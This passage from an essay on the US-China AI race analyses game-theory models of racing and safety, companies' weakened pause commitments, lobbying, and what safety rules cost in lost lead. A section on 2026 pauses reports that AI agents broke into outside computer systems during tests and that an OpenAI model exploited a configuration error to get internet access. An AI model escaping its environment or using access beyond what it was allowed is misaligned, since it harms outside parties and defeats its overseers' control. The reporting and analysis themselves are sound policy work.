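Researchers could also compare how long Chinese developers take to match three kinds of American methods: those that companies published, those they kept secret but used in models they sold access to, and those they used only internally. Similar delays for all three would suggest that China relies mainly on its own research, while much longer delays for the secret methods would suggest that it relies on copying. Repeating the comparison before and after companies block fraudulent accounts would show how much distillation contributes.

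An American slowdown would provide the most direct evidence. If Chinese progress slowed a few months later, that would strongly suggest that China had been following the United States. If it continued at full speed, China must have been able to improve without American help. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to test this, especially while its American competitors keep releasing models that Chinese developers can learn from.

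## How a race changes the effort put into safety

Faster American progress could affect the world even if it never changes who leads, because it can change how carefully developers in both countries work. A company that skips a month of testing gains a month on its rivals. If the rivals skip a month too, none of them gains an advantage, and all of them sell less-tested AI systems. Game theorists have built several models of this problem.

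### Two games with the same choices

In the simplest models, the United States and China each decide whether to hold back or speed up. The numbers below show how much each government likes an outcome, with the American score first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US speeds up | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by speeding up, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by speeding up and 3 by holding back. If China speeds up, the United States scores 2 by speeding up and 1 by holding back. China has the same incentives, so both countries speed up and score 2, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

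| Stag hunt | China holds back | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US speeds up | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, each country's best choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Suppose the United States thinks there is a chance q that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and speeding up is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q, so holding back is better when q is above one half.

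The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2q for holding back and 2 + 2q for speeding up, so speeding up is one point better however much the countries trust each other. Reassurance could therefore prevent a race in a stag hunt, but preventing one in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would rather race alone than have both sides hold back, while in a stag hunt it prefers that both hold back. Which game the countries are in depends partly on how dangerous racing is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each government values winning at 100, joint restraint at 80, losing to the other country at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer always wins and two racers have equal chances. With a 10% risk of catastrophe from racing, racing alone is worth 90, which beats 80, so the countries are in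 a prisoner's dilemma. With a 30% risk, racing alone is worth only 70, so they are in a stag hunt, and each should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 68% likely to do so. With a 50% risk, that threshold falls to 33%.

Each government's choice depends on how large it believes the risk is. If Beijing thinks the risk is 10% and Washington thinks it is 30%, China will race whatever the Americans do, and the United States will race because China does. Someone who thinks, as Andreessen does, that the danger is negligible and the benefits are large would reject both tables, because on that view the best outcome is for both countries to speed up.

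Danger deters a country much less when it expects its rival to race anyway. In the example, if China is racing, the United States gets 70 by joining and 40 by staying out, and the chance of catastrophe reduces both payoffs by the same proportion. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan finds something similar with a more elaborate model, where the harm from a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to race and even serious accidents don't deter anyone. But this holds only if joining the race adds little danger. If American entry raised the risk from 30% to more than 60%, the United States would do better to stay out.

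The incentive to break a joint pause also depends on how quickly the other country would detect the breach. The lone racer in the prisoner's dilemma gets 4 only if the other country doesn't respond in time. If China could detect an American breach quickly and speed up too, the United States would end up closer to 2 and would no longer benefit from breaking the pause.

The size of the lead also affects whether each country wants to race. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run if the opponent has ten miles to go, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. With the invented values above and no risk of catastrophe, a country prefers a race to joint restraint only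 if its chance of winning is above two-thirds.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States should race less if China catches up. They argue from national self-interest, and they accept that a leader has more reason to race if each further step ahead is worth more than the last. So a long lead could make the United States less interested in a truce, even if it gave American developers more time to be careful.

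### Trading safety for speed

Real developers can be a little more or less careful, which the two tables don't allow. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres its model on that choice. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. If the winner's safety is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

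In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much talent affects who wins, relative to cutting corners on safety. Talent mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when µ is small.

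Suppose there are n teams, and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ equals 1/n, which gives:

s = µ / (e × n)

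(Safety stays at 1 if the formula gives more than that.) At this level no team gains by changing its safety alone, which is what economists call a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
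| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, a team that puts no effort into safety is certain to cause a disaster, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The direction of the effects is more informative. For the same number of teams, lower enmity reduces the danger in every column. Adding teams usually increases it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

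In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to make up for it, and two teams that learn they are close both cut safety to get ahead. This is an argument against publishing who is ahead, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

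When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is its enmity toward the leader. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above D/e, so D/e is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. A team that leads by 0.3, against a rival with an enmity of 1, faces a 70% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the rival's enmity cuts that to 40%.

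### When safety research backfires

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the race ends when one team builds its AI, so a losing team never harms anyone, however careless it was. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two countries that can each cause a disaster for both. The countries learn more about a military technology over time. In each period, each country can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Both consider a disaster worse than losing.

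In this model, making the technology safer can increase the danger, because countries may then deploy versions they would otherwise have left alone. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20% each time a country deploys it, both countries wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only a weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version immediately. With the example's other numbers, cutting the risk from 21% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%.

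Further safety improvements do help once both countries are already deploying their most powerful AI systems. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help than harm them. For less hostile rivals, a modest advance in safety may be worse than none. This complicates Amodei's plan to slow down and spend the time on alignment research, since partial success could persuade both countries to deploy systems they had been right to fear.

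*Safety Not Guaranteed* also compares close races with lopsided ones. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard waits until it has caught up before taking risks with safety, so a close race is more dangerous. If they are very hostile and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with what it has, it takes those risks while it is behind. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely. The leader may also rush to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster.

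So a longer lead could make a race more dangerous at first and then less, as the laggard goes from being level with the leader, to being desperate to catch up, to having no hope of catching up. Chinese developers, five to eight months behind, look capable enough to be in the middle group, but the model doesn't establish whether the two governments are hostile enough. Stafford and colleagues warn against using it to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap, and suggest that reducing enmity, which never makes the race riskier in their model, may work better. The model also leaves out the possibility that the country behind attacks its rival, which is central to *The Manhattan Trap*.

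The gap may also affect whether the two sides can make a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines a pact in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead brings large rewards, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

### How many rivals, and how decisive the contest

During the Second World War, some physicists on the American bomb project feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to stop if the chance was above about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the main danger was that the physicists had used the wrong model. An early hydrogen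 bomb later released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they had misjudged one of its ingredients.

In Polborn's model of AI development, the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone, just as an atomic bomb that ignited the atmosphere would have killed everyone, whoever built it. A developer that is more careful than its least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all developers are therefore equally careless, and the one that most wants to win determines how careless they are.

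The danger also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. Polborn finds that if slightly stronger AI makes victory almost certain, all the developers will drop their restrictions, even if they care far less about winning than about avoiding catastrophe. Competitors who believe that the winner takes everything could therefore race recklessly even if they are wrong.

Polborn finds that two competitors are more dangerous than one, and usually more dangerous than three or more. A small edge is less likely to decide the winner when there are many others to beat. With N equal competitors, the benefit of a small edge is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two competitors and 0.16 for five.

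The model he later published with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda has the opposite result. In it, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, the industry spends more of it on speed and the danger rises. One economist worked on both models, so the results differ because of the models' assumptions. I would put little weight on any general claim about how the number of competitors affects safety, and it isn't even clear how to count them when two countries contain many companies.

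The later model also has a critical number of companies above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, yet they all keep racing. In an article from the university where she and Bueno de Mesquita work (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

The effect of extra resources depends on the same critical number of companies. More resources for each company can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because there is enough for both speed and safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Cheap electricity and quick permits for American data centres could therefore make AGI either safer or more dangerous.

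In one model of competing companies, if a company can convince its rivals that it will stick to a slower, safer approach, they slow down too, and they can all end up better off. This contradicts the common assumption that restraint by one competitor only helps the others. However, the model does not cover governments, which can hide military projects.

### What people did in an experimental race

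All these models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) instead observed how people behave. They paired volunteers recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a new technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 units of experimental currency, and each round also paid a small amount, which was higher for unsafe moves. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in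 proportion to the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules give players a strong incentive to take a small risk. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose safe split the prize and get 59 units each. If one of them instead makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize with a setback risk of under 7%, and can expect about 103 units. If both always choose unsafe, each can expect only about 27. The incentives are much closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma than to those of a stag hunt.

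Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The data supported neither. They added the 10% group later, after participants had behaved differently from their original model. That group seems to have played unsafe somewhat more often than the others. (The effect sizes point that way, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.)

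The findings in the paper's title come from exploratory analysis, which researchers choose after seeing some of the results, so the patterns it finds are more likely to be due to chance. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. The coefficient of about 0.6 means the odds rose by roughly 80%, enough to turn a 50% chance of an unsafe move into 65%. In the statistical model the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance. That model allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the apparent reaction to rivals may reflect those differences.

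The evidence on falling behind is weaker. After both players had made safe moves, the odds of an unsafe move fell by about a quarter for each step a player was ahead. This effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

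Even the reaction to rivals doesn't show that competition makes people careless, because every participant had a competitor and there was no group without one for comparison. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in a race to AGI, people all over the world would share it. A developer would then have even less reason to be careful than the players did, because its caution would protect it only from its own mistakes.

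The participants played for small sums, with no boards, regulators or reputations to consider. Companies' records are more direct evidence of how they behave. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but the researchers reported their failed predictions, and nothing suggests that the funding affected the results.

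### A longer lead or a faster pace

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader's safety depends on its lead and its rival's enmity, but not on the pace of progress. To put the lead in months, suppose that full precautions would take a developer a year. A six-month lead is then 0.5, which allows a safety of 0.5 against a rival with an enmity of 1. A nine-month lead allows 0.75. If both countries double their pace and the lead stays at six months, the capability gap doubles, but the rival also gains twice as much progress from each month of testing it skips, so the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

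A faster pace could also leave less time for precautions. A three-month safety test takes up a quarter of the time between models released yearly, but half the time between models released every six months. Unless testing speeds up too, developers have to skip more of it to keep to the schedule.

In the formula, only the leading company's closest rival matters, and that rival may well be American. If so, a longer lead over China makes the leader no safer unless common rules bind both it and its American rivals.

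The follower's enmity, meaning how much China would dread an American victory, limits the leader's safety. This gives the United States a reason to care how China sees its plans. Suppose export controls lengthen the lead from six months to nine, but also raise Chinese enmity from 0.6 to 0.9. The leader's safety stays at 0.83 despite the extra three months. If American officials announced a speedup as a drive for dominance and China matched it, the leader's safety could fall, because enmity could rise without the lead getting any longer.

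## What competition has done to company policies and laws

Models of a race usually treat all rivals alike, but which rival a developer fears matters for American policy. If American companies cut corners mainly because of each other, Congress could relieve much of the pressure with rules that bind them all. Those rules would do much less on their own if the pressure came from China.

AI experts consider competitive pressure dangerous, but surveys of them don't separate competition between companies from competition between countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The researchers asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. One of these risks, "competitive dynamics", covered both races between AI developers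 and races between "state-like actors", so an expert worried about it could have been thinking of OpenAI and Anthropic or of the US and China.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts who rated it put the chance that it would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 at 16.6% if companies and governments carried on as before. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or harm on a similar scale to things like democracy. This threshold is far below extinction, and a single bad hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses.

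The experts thought that practical, cost-effective precautions would cut the 16.6% to about 7%, a larger proportional fall than for the other two top-ranked risks. They seem to regard racing as more of a habit that rules could change than something inevitable. But the survey didn't specify the precautions, so each expert imagined a different set, and the percentages are averages of opinion, not measured frequencies. Some critics of the race story, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-authored the study, and many of its co-authors also took part as experts.

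### Anthropic's promise to pause

Company policies show the pressure more directly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version said the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

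Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues that if it paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is close to Polborn's model, in which the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone.

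Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain situations involving a "highly capable" model. It currently defines this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
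| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that strong argument | Delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| Some close competitor cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

Anthropic doesn't write out the last row, but it follows from the other two and describes the situation most like a race. Even then, if Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies are creating similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the decision. Anthropic must also publish a comparison of its safety measures with its competitors'.

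The policy refers to "competitors" and "AI developers" without singling out China. At present, the competitors most likely to build such a model soon after Anthropic are American, since Chinese developers are five to eight months behind in general ability. But if DeepSeek caught up but had poor safeguards, Anthropic's promise to delay would lapse, even if OpenAI and Google had excellent safeguards. American rules would therefore remove most of the pressure for now, but pressure from Chinese companies could grow if they catch up.

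China also has a less direct influence on the policy. In a post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change partly on "an anti-regulatory political climate" in which the government puts AI competitiveness and economic growth first. In Washington, competitiveness mostly means competing with China. Anthropic also pointed out that no company can yet protect its models from the most capable state hackers, and that this would probably require help from the national security agencies.

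The company acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while reckless competitors pull ahead, "has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise in anticipation of pressure. Another reason for giving it up was that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive to understate risks may have made the promise less valuable than it looked.

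One critic, the blogger thezvi, read the new policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as allowing Anthropic to release a potentially unsafe model as long as someone else had done it first. Another critic, commenting on *responsible scaling policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The old policy did have an exception, though. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI recklessly. The new version allows Anthropic to do so in response to an ordinary commercial rival.

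OpenAI made this move before Anthropic did. In April 2025, it allowed itself to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When several companies adopt conditions like this, a single developer that releases such a system can free all of them to relax their safety commitments.

### Pauses that happened anyway

Companies can pause development even when their policies don't require it. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still stop developing its systems whenever it thought it should. That summer, AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems during tests. In August and September both companies paused some of their training, and OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

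The best-documented pause began in September, after an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed research environments. The agents found several. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company now bars internet access while it trains frontier models. Three weeks after the restart, METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, so the company may not have found every vulnerability before it resumed training.

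These pauses contradict the strong claim that no company can stop while its rivals keep going. OpenAI stopped even though it was competing with Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers. It also gave up, at least for a time, the revenue from a finished or nearly finished model, a larger sacrifice than a short break in training.

But the pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that hasn't yet appeared. OpenAI stopped after its systems had caused trouble for other people, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has to think about lawyers, customers and regulators, and carrying on could easily have done it more harm than stopping. A risk that safety researchers have only forecast creates much less of this pressure.

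The pauses were also short. Eleven days is 5% to 7% of a five-to-eight-month lead over China, but nearly a fifth of a two-month lead over another American company. If fear of losing ground limits how long a company will stop, competition from American rivals limits it more than competition from China does. It probably helped that OpenAI and Anthropic had their incidents in the same few months, since neither could take full advantage of the other's difficulties. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks went further than OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic's written policy didn't require that either.

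### China as an argument against regulation

A company that opposes a law binding every large developer can't easily argue that it would lose ground to its American rivals, but it can still argue that it would lose ground to China. That may be why companies emphasize Chinese competition so much in their lobbying, even though Anthropic's own safety policy doesn't single it out.

Opponents of regulation were already citing an AI arms race with China before today's AI models existed. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, they used the argument in campaigns against a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. But privacy and antitrust rules have little to do with how quickly a laboratory can train a frontier model.

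The first big fight over frontier AI itself was about SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill. The website funded by Andreessen's firm said the bill would help China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the China argument worked, though the argument may have helped make opposing the bill respectable.

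In 2025 the campaign turned to stopping state laws in general. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead", as Transformer reports. OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal in its comments on the White House's Action Plan that year. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Transformer isn't neutral, since its main funder has close links to Anthropic, which has welcomed some of these laws.

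The people behind these campaigns may sincerely fear China. One way to check is to see whether they also support the policies that would slow China down most. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules want to sell China advanced chips. His main example is Sacks, who opposed AI safety regulation while working to loosen export controls. Alexander thinks selling China technology has never kept it dependent on the seller, but Sacks's position is consistent if he believes it does, so the test can at most suggest whether someone's fear is sincere.

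Common rules would let American companies slow down together, but fear of China is the main argument against such rules. A policy meant to protect the American lead over China can therefore preserve the race among American companies that makes them less careful.

### The laws that passed, and the president's guardrails

The argument that the US must beat China has not stopped states from passing AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed this moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But some of the Senate's fiercest critics of China, such as Josh Hawley, had opposed it from early on, and evidently didn't think that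 beating China required leaving AI companies unregulated.

California passed its transparency law, SB 53, less than three months later. Trump responded that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking Sacks to draft a single federal law to replace them, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Later that month, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which resembles California's law. Illinois has also passed AI laws, including a 2025 ban on using AI to provide therapy.

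The California and New York laws are much lighter than SB 1047. They mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and report serious incidents to the government. Companies had already promised to do some of this voluntarily. Opponents of regulation failed to stop states from passing laws, but they may have had more success in limiting what the laws require. It's hard to say how much of that success came from concern about competition with China and how much from the usual influence of a rich industry in its home state.

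Trump's remarks on AI went back and forth during 2026. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that in September he telephoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told him that fears of AI taking over were "a hoax" and that people who criticised AI might be helping China. At about the same time, he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. At the end of the month he signed a voluntary safety accord with six large companies. The accord sets no consequences for a company that breaks it, according to SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*.

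Trump sounded more flexible in an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast on 8 November, just after the Democrats won the midterm elections. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He said he would work with Democrats on AI safety but didn't name a rule he would accept.

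Trump justified his caution by saying, wrongly, that China has no guardrails. China does, however, require little of developers before they release a powerful model. Lautier reports that when the interviewer, Ross Douthat, said China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump replied that whatever Xi says there is law. That reply undercuts Trump's argument, because a leader with so much power could impose guardrails overnight.

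Trump's condition would still allow a safety law that delayed American developers by a few days or weeks, because the United States would remain in first place. Whether a law meets the condition depends on how much of the American lead it would use up.

### What safety rules would cost in months

In his *Astral Codex Ten* essay, Scott Alexander makes the most explicit attempt to answer that question. He is sympathetic to safety rules but assumes for the sake of argument that the United States should win the race.

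Alexander estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He then calculates what rules like those in the California and New York laws would cost. METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, by his estimate. He assumes similar testing would cost a company $25 million, because companies pay higher salaries. He expects training a model like GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to that cost.

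People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for the rules he expects safety campaigners to ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs 2% more, the largest model a company can afford is about 2% smaller, and the American advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

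Alexander stops there, but his figures can also be used to calculate an answer in days. If ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years, and each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute advantage. The table applies this relationship to his estimate and to two much higher ones. Alexander himself raises the highest, which assumes that his 1% is really 10% and that there are ten such rules.

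| Rules add to training costs | American compute advantage | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 20% | 8.3 times | 1 to 2 months |
| 100% | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |

Chinese models are closer behind than the one to two years he gives, but that makes the lost time smaller by this measure. If ten times the compute adds only five to eight months to the American lead, because Chinese developers copy so much, a 2% loss of compute shortens the lead by one or two days.

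Chip policy affects the American lead far more than laws like California's do. Alexander cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that allowing large sales of advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in newly added compute from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same conversion, that would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

Alexander also argues that safety rules could extend America's lead. Security that keeps an AI system from escaping a data centre also helps to keep Chinese spies out, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle. A small rule now might prevent a disaster that would lead to much harsher rules later. These benefits are plausible but easy to overstate. California's law, for instance, makes companies disclose how they protect their models' weights, but disclosure doesn't ensure that the protection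 is good.

Alexander makes an exception for rules on how people use AI. Colorado's 2024 law would require schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess each year whether it discriminates. These assessments would add little to the cost of training a model, but they could put small organisations off using AI at all. Since China hopes to gain most from using AI across its economy, Alexander thinks such rules could damage America's position more than safety tests on frontier models.

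The most serious weakness in his estimate is that it converts delay into money. A company can spend 1% more on training and hardly notice, but it can't recover a month spent waiting. If a law made every American developer test each finished model for 30 days before release, the American lead in publicly released models would shrink by up to 30 days, however many chips the companies owned. That is up to a fifth of a five-month lead.

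If developers can train the next model while they test the last one, a 30-day wait before release makes every model 30 days late but shrinks the lead only once. The delays add up if work on the next model also has to wait for the tests. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months, and a law forbids it to use each model to help build the next for three months. If the company could do nothing useful in the meantime, each generation would take nine months. After two generations it would be six months behind where it would otherwise have been, and a lead of five or six months would be gone. The actual loss would be smaller, because the company would get some work done with older models and Chinese developers would have less to copy.

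With these numbers, Alexander answers the objection to the laws that states have passed, none of which makes a frontier developer wait for months. The objection still applies to the mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants, because that rule is supposed to slow development down. Its supporters therefore can't claim that it would barely reduce the American lead. They have to show that the added safety is worth losing part of the lead, or that China would slow down too.

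## What an American lead would mean for the rest of the world

Giving up part of the American lead is a loss for the world only if the lead was benefiting it. People in Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia can't vote in the United States or China, so they have to judge both governments partly by how they treat outsiders. In the welfare formula, the question is how much better A, a world where the United States comes first, would be than C, a world where China does.

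### The case for preferring American power

The United States has elections that remove governments, courts that can stop officials, and newspapers that publish official secrets. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gave the United States 84 points out of 100 and China 9 in its 2025 report, which covered the year before Trump returned to office.

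American institutions have corrected the misuse of technology before. In 2013 newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, showing that the National Security Agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the programme was unlawful, and Congress voted the next month to end it. In China, censors would have suppressed the story, and no court can overrule the Communist Party.

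China's treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the Xinjiang region, is the strongest evidence of what the Party does with surveillance technology. Human Rights Watch examined an app the police there used and reported in 2019 that it flagged people for things like using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. Researchers estimate that China detained a million people or more. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

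The people of Taiwan have a different reason to fear a Chinese lead. Taiwan is a democracy of 23 million people, and the Chinese government refuses to rule out taking it by force. A Chinese military advantage in AI could make an invasion or blockade more likely to succeed, and so more tempting.

Alliances also count in America's favour. Dozens of countries have defence treaties with the United States, while China's only formal ally is North Korea. Some American allies have leverage over American AI, because it depends on Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. Taiwan has no defence treaty, but its chip factories give it leverage too. Most poor countries have nothing comparable. Even rich allies can't count on good treatment. In January 2026, Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs for opposing an American takeover of Greenland, though he withdrew the threat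 within days.

Anthropic's policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), gives repression and the balance of power as reasons to stay ahead of China's government.

An American lead wouldn't do much for people who already live under the Chinese Communist Party. Chinese police can use models that are six months behind the best, and they built the Xinjiang surveillance system with technology far weaker than today's. Repression inside China therefore strengthens the case for an American lead only if a Chinese lead would spread that repression to other countries or keep the Party in power when it would otherwise have fallen.

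There is some evidence that AI surveillance would spread from China to other countries. In 2019 Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies in 63 countries. But he also found American surveillance technology in 32, and foreign governments usually buy Chinese systems by choice rather than under pressure from Beijing.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in the newsletter ChinAI, criticizes the company for confidence without evidence. By its account, Anthropic's paper describes one future in which America has a commanding lead and another in which China stays level with the US and "authoritarian AI leadership" results. That treats parity as a Chinese victory, though parity might be the best available outcome for a country that fears both powers.

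### How the two countries have used force

Robert Wright, an American who writes the Nonzero newsletter, accepts for the sake of argument that China's political system makes its leadership worrying. He asks why American dominance shouldn't be worrying too, and compares how the two countries have treated other countries.

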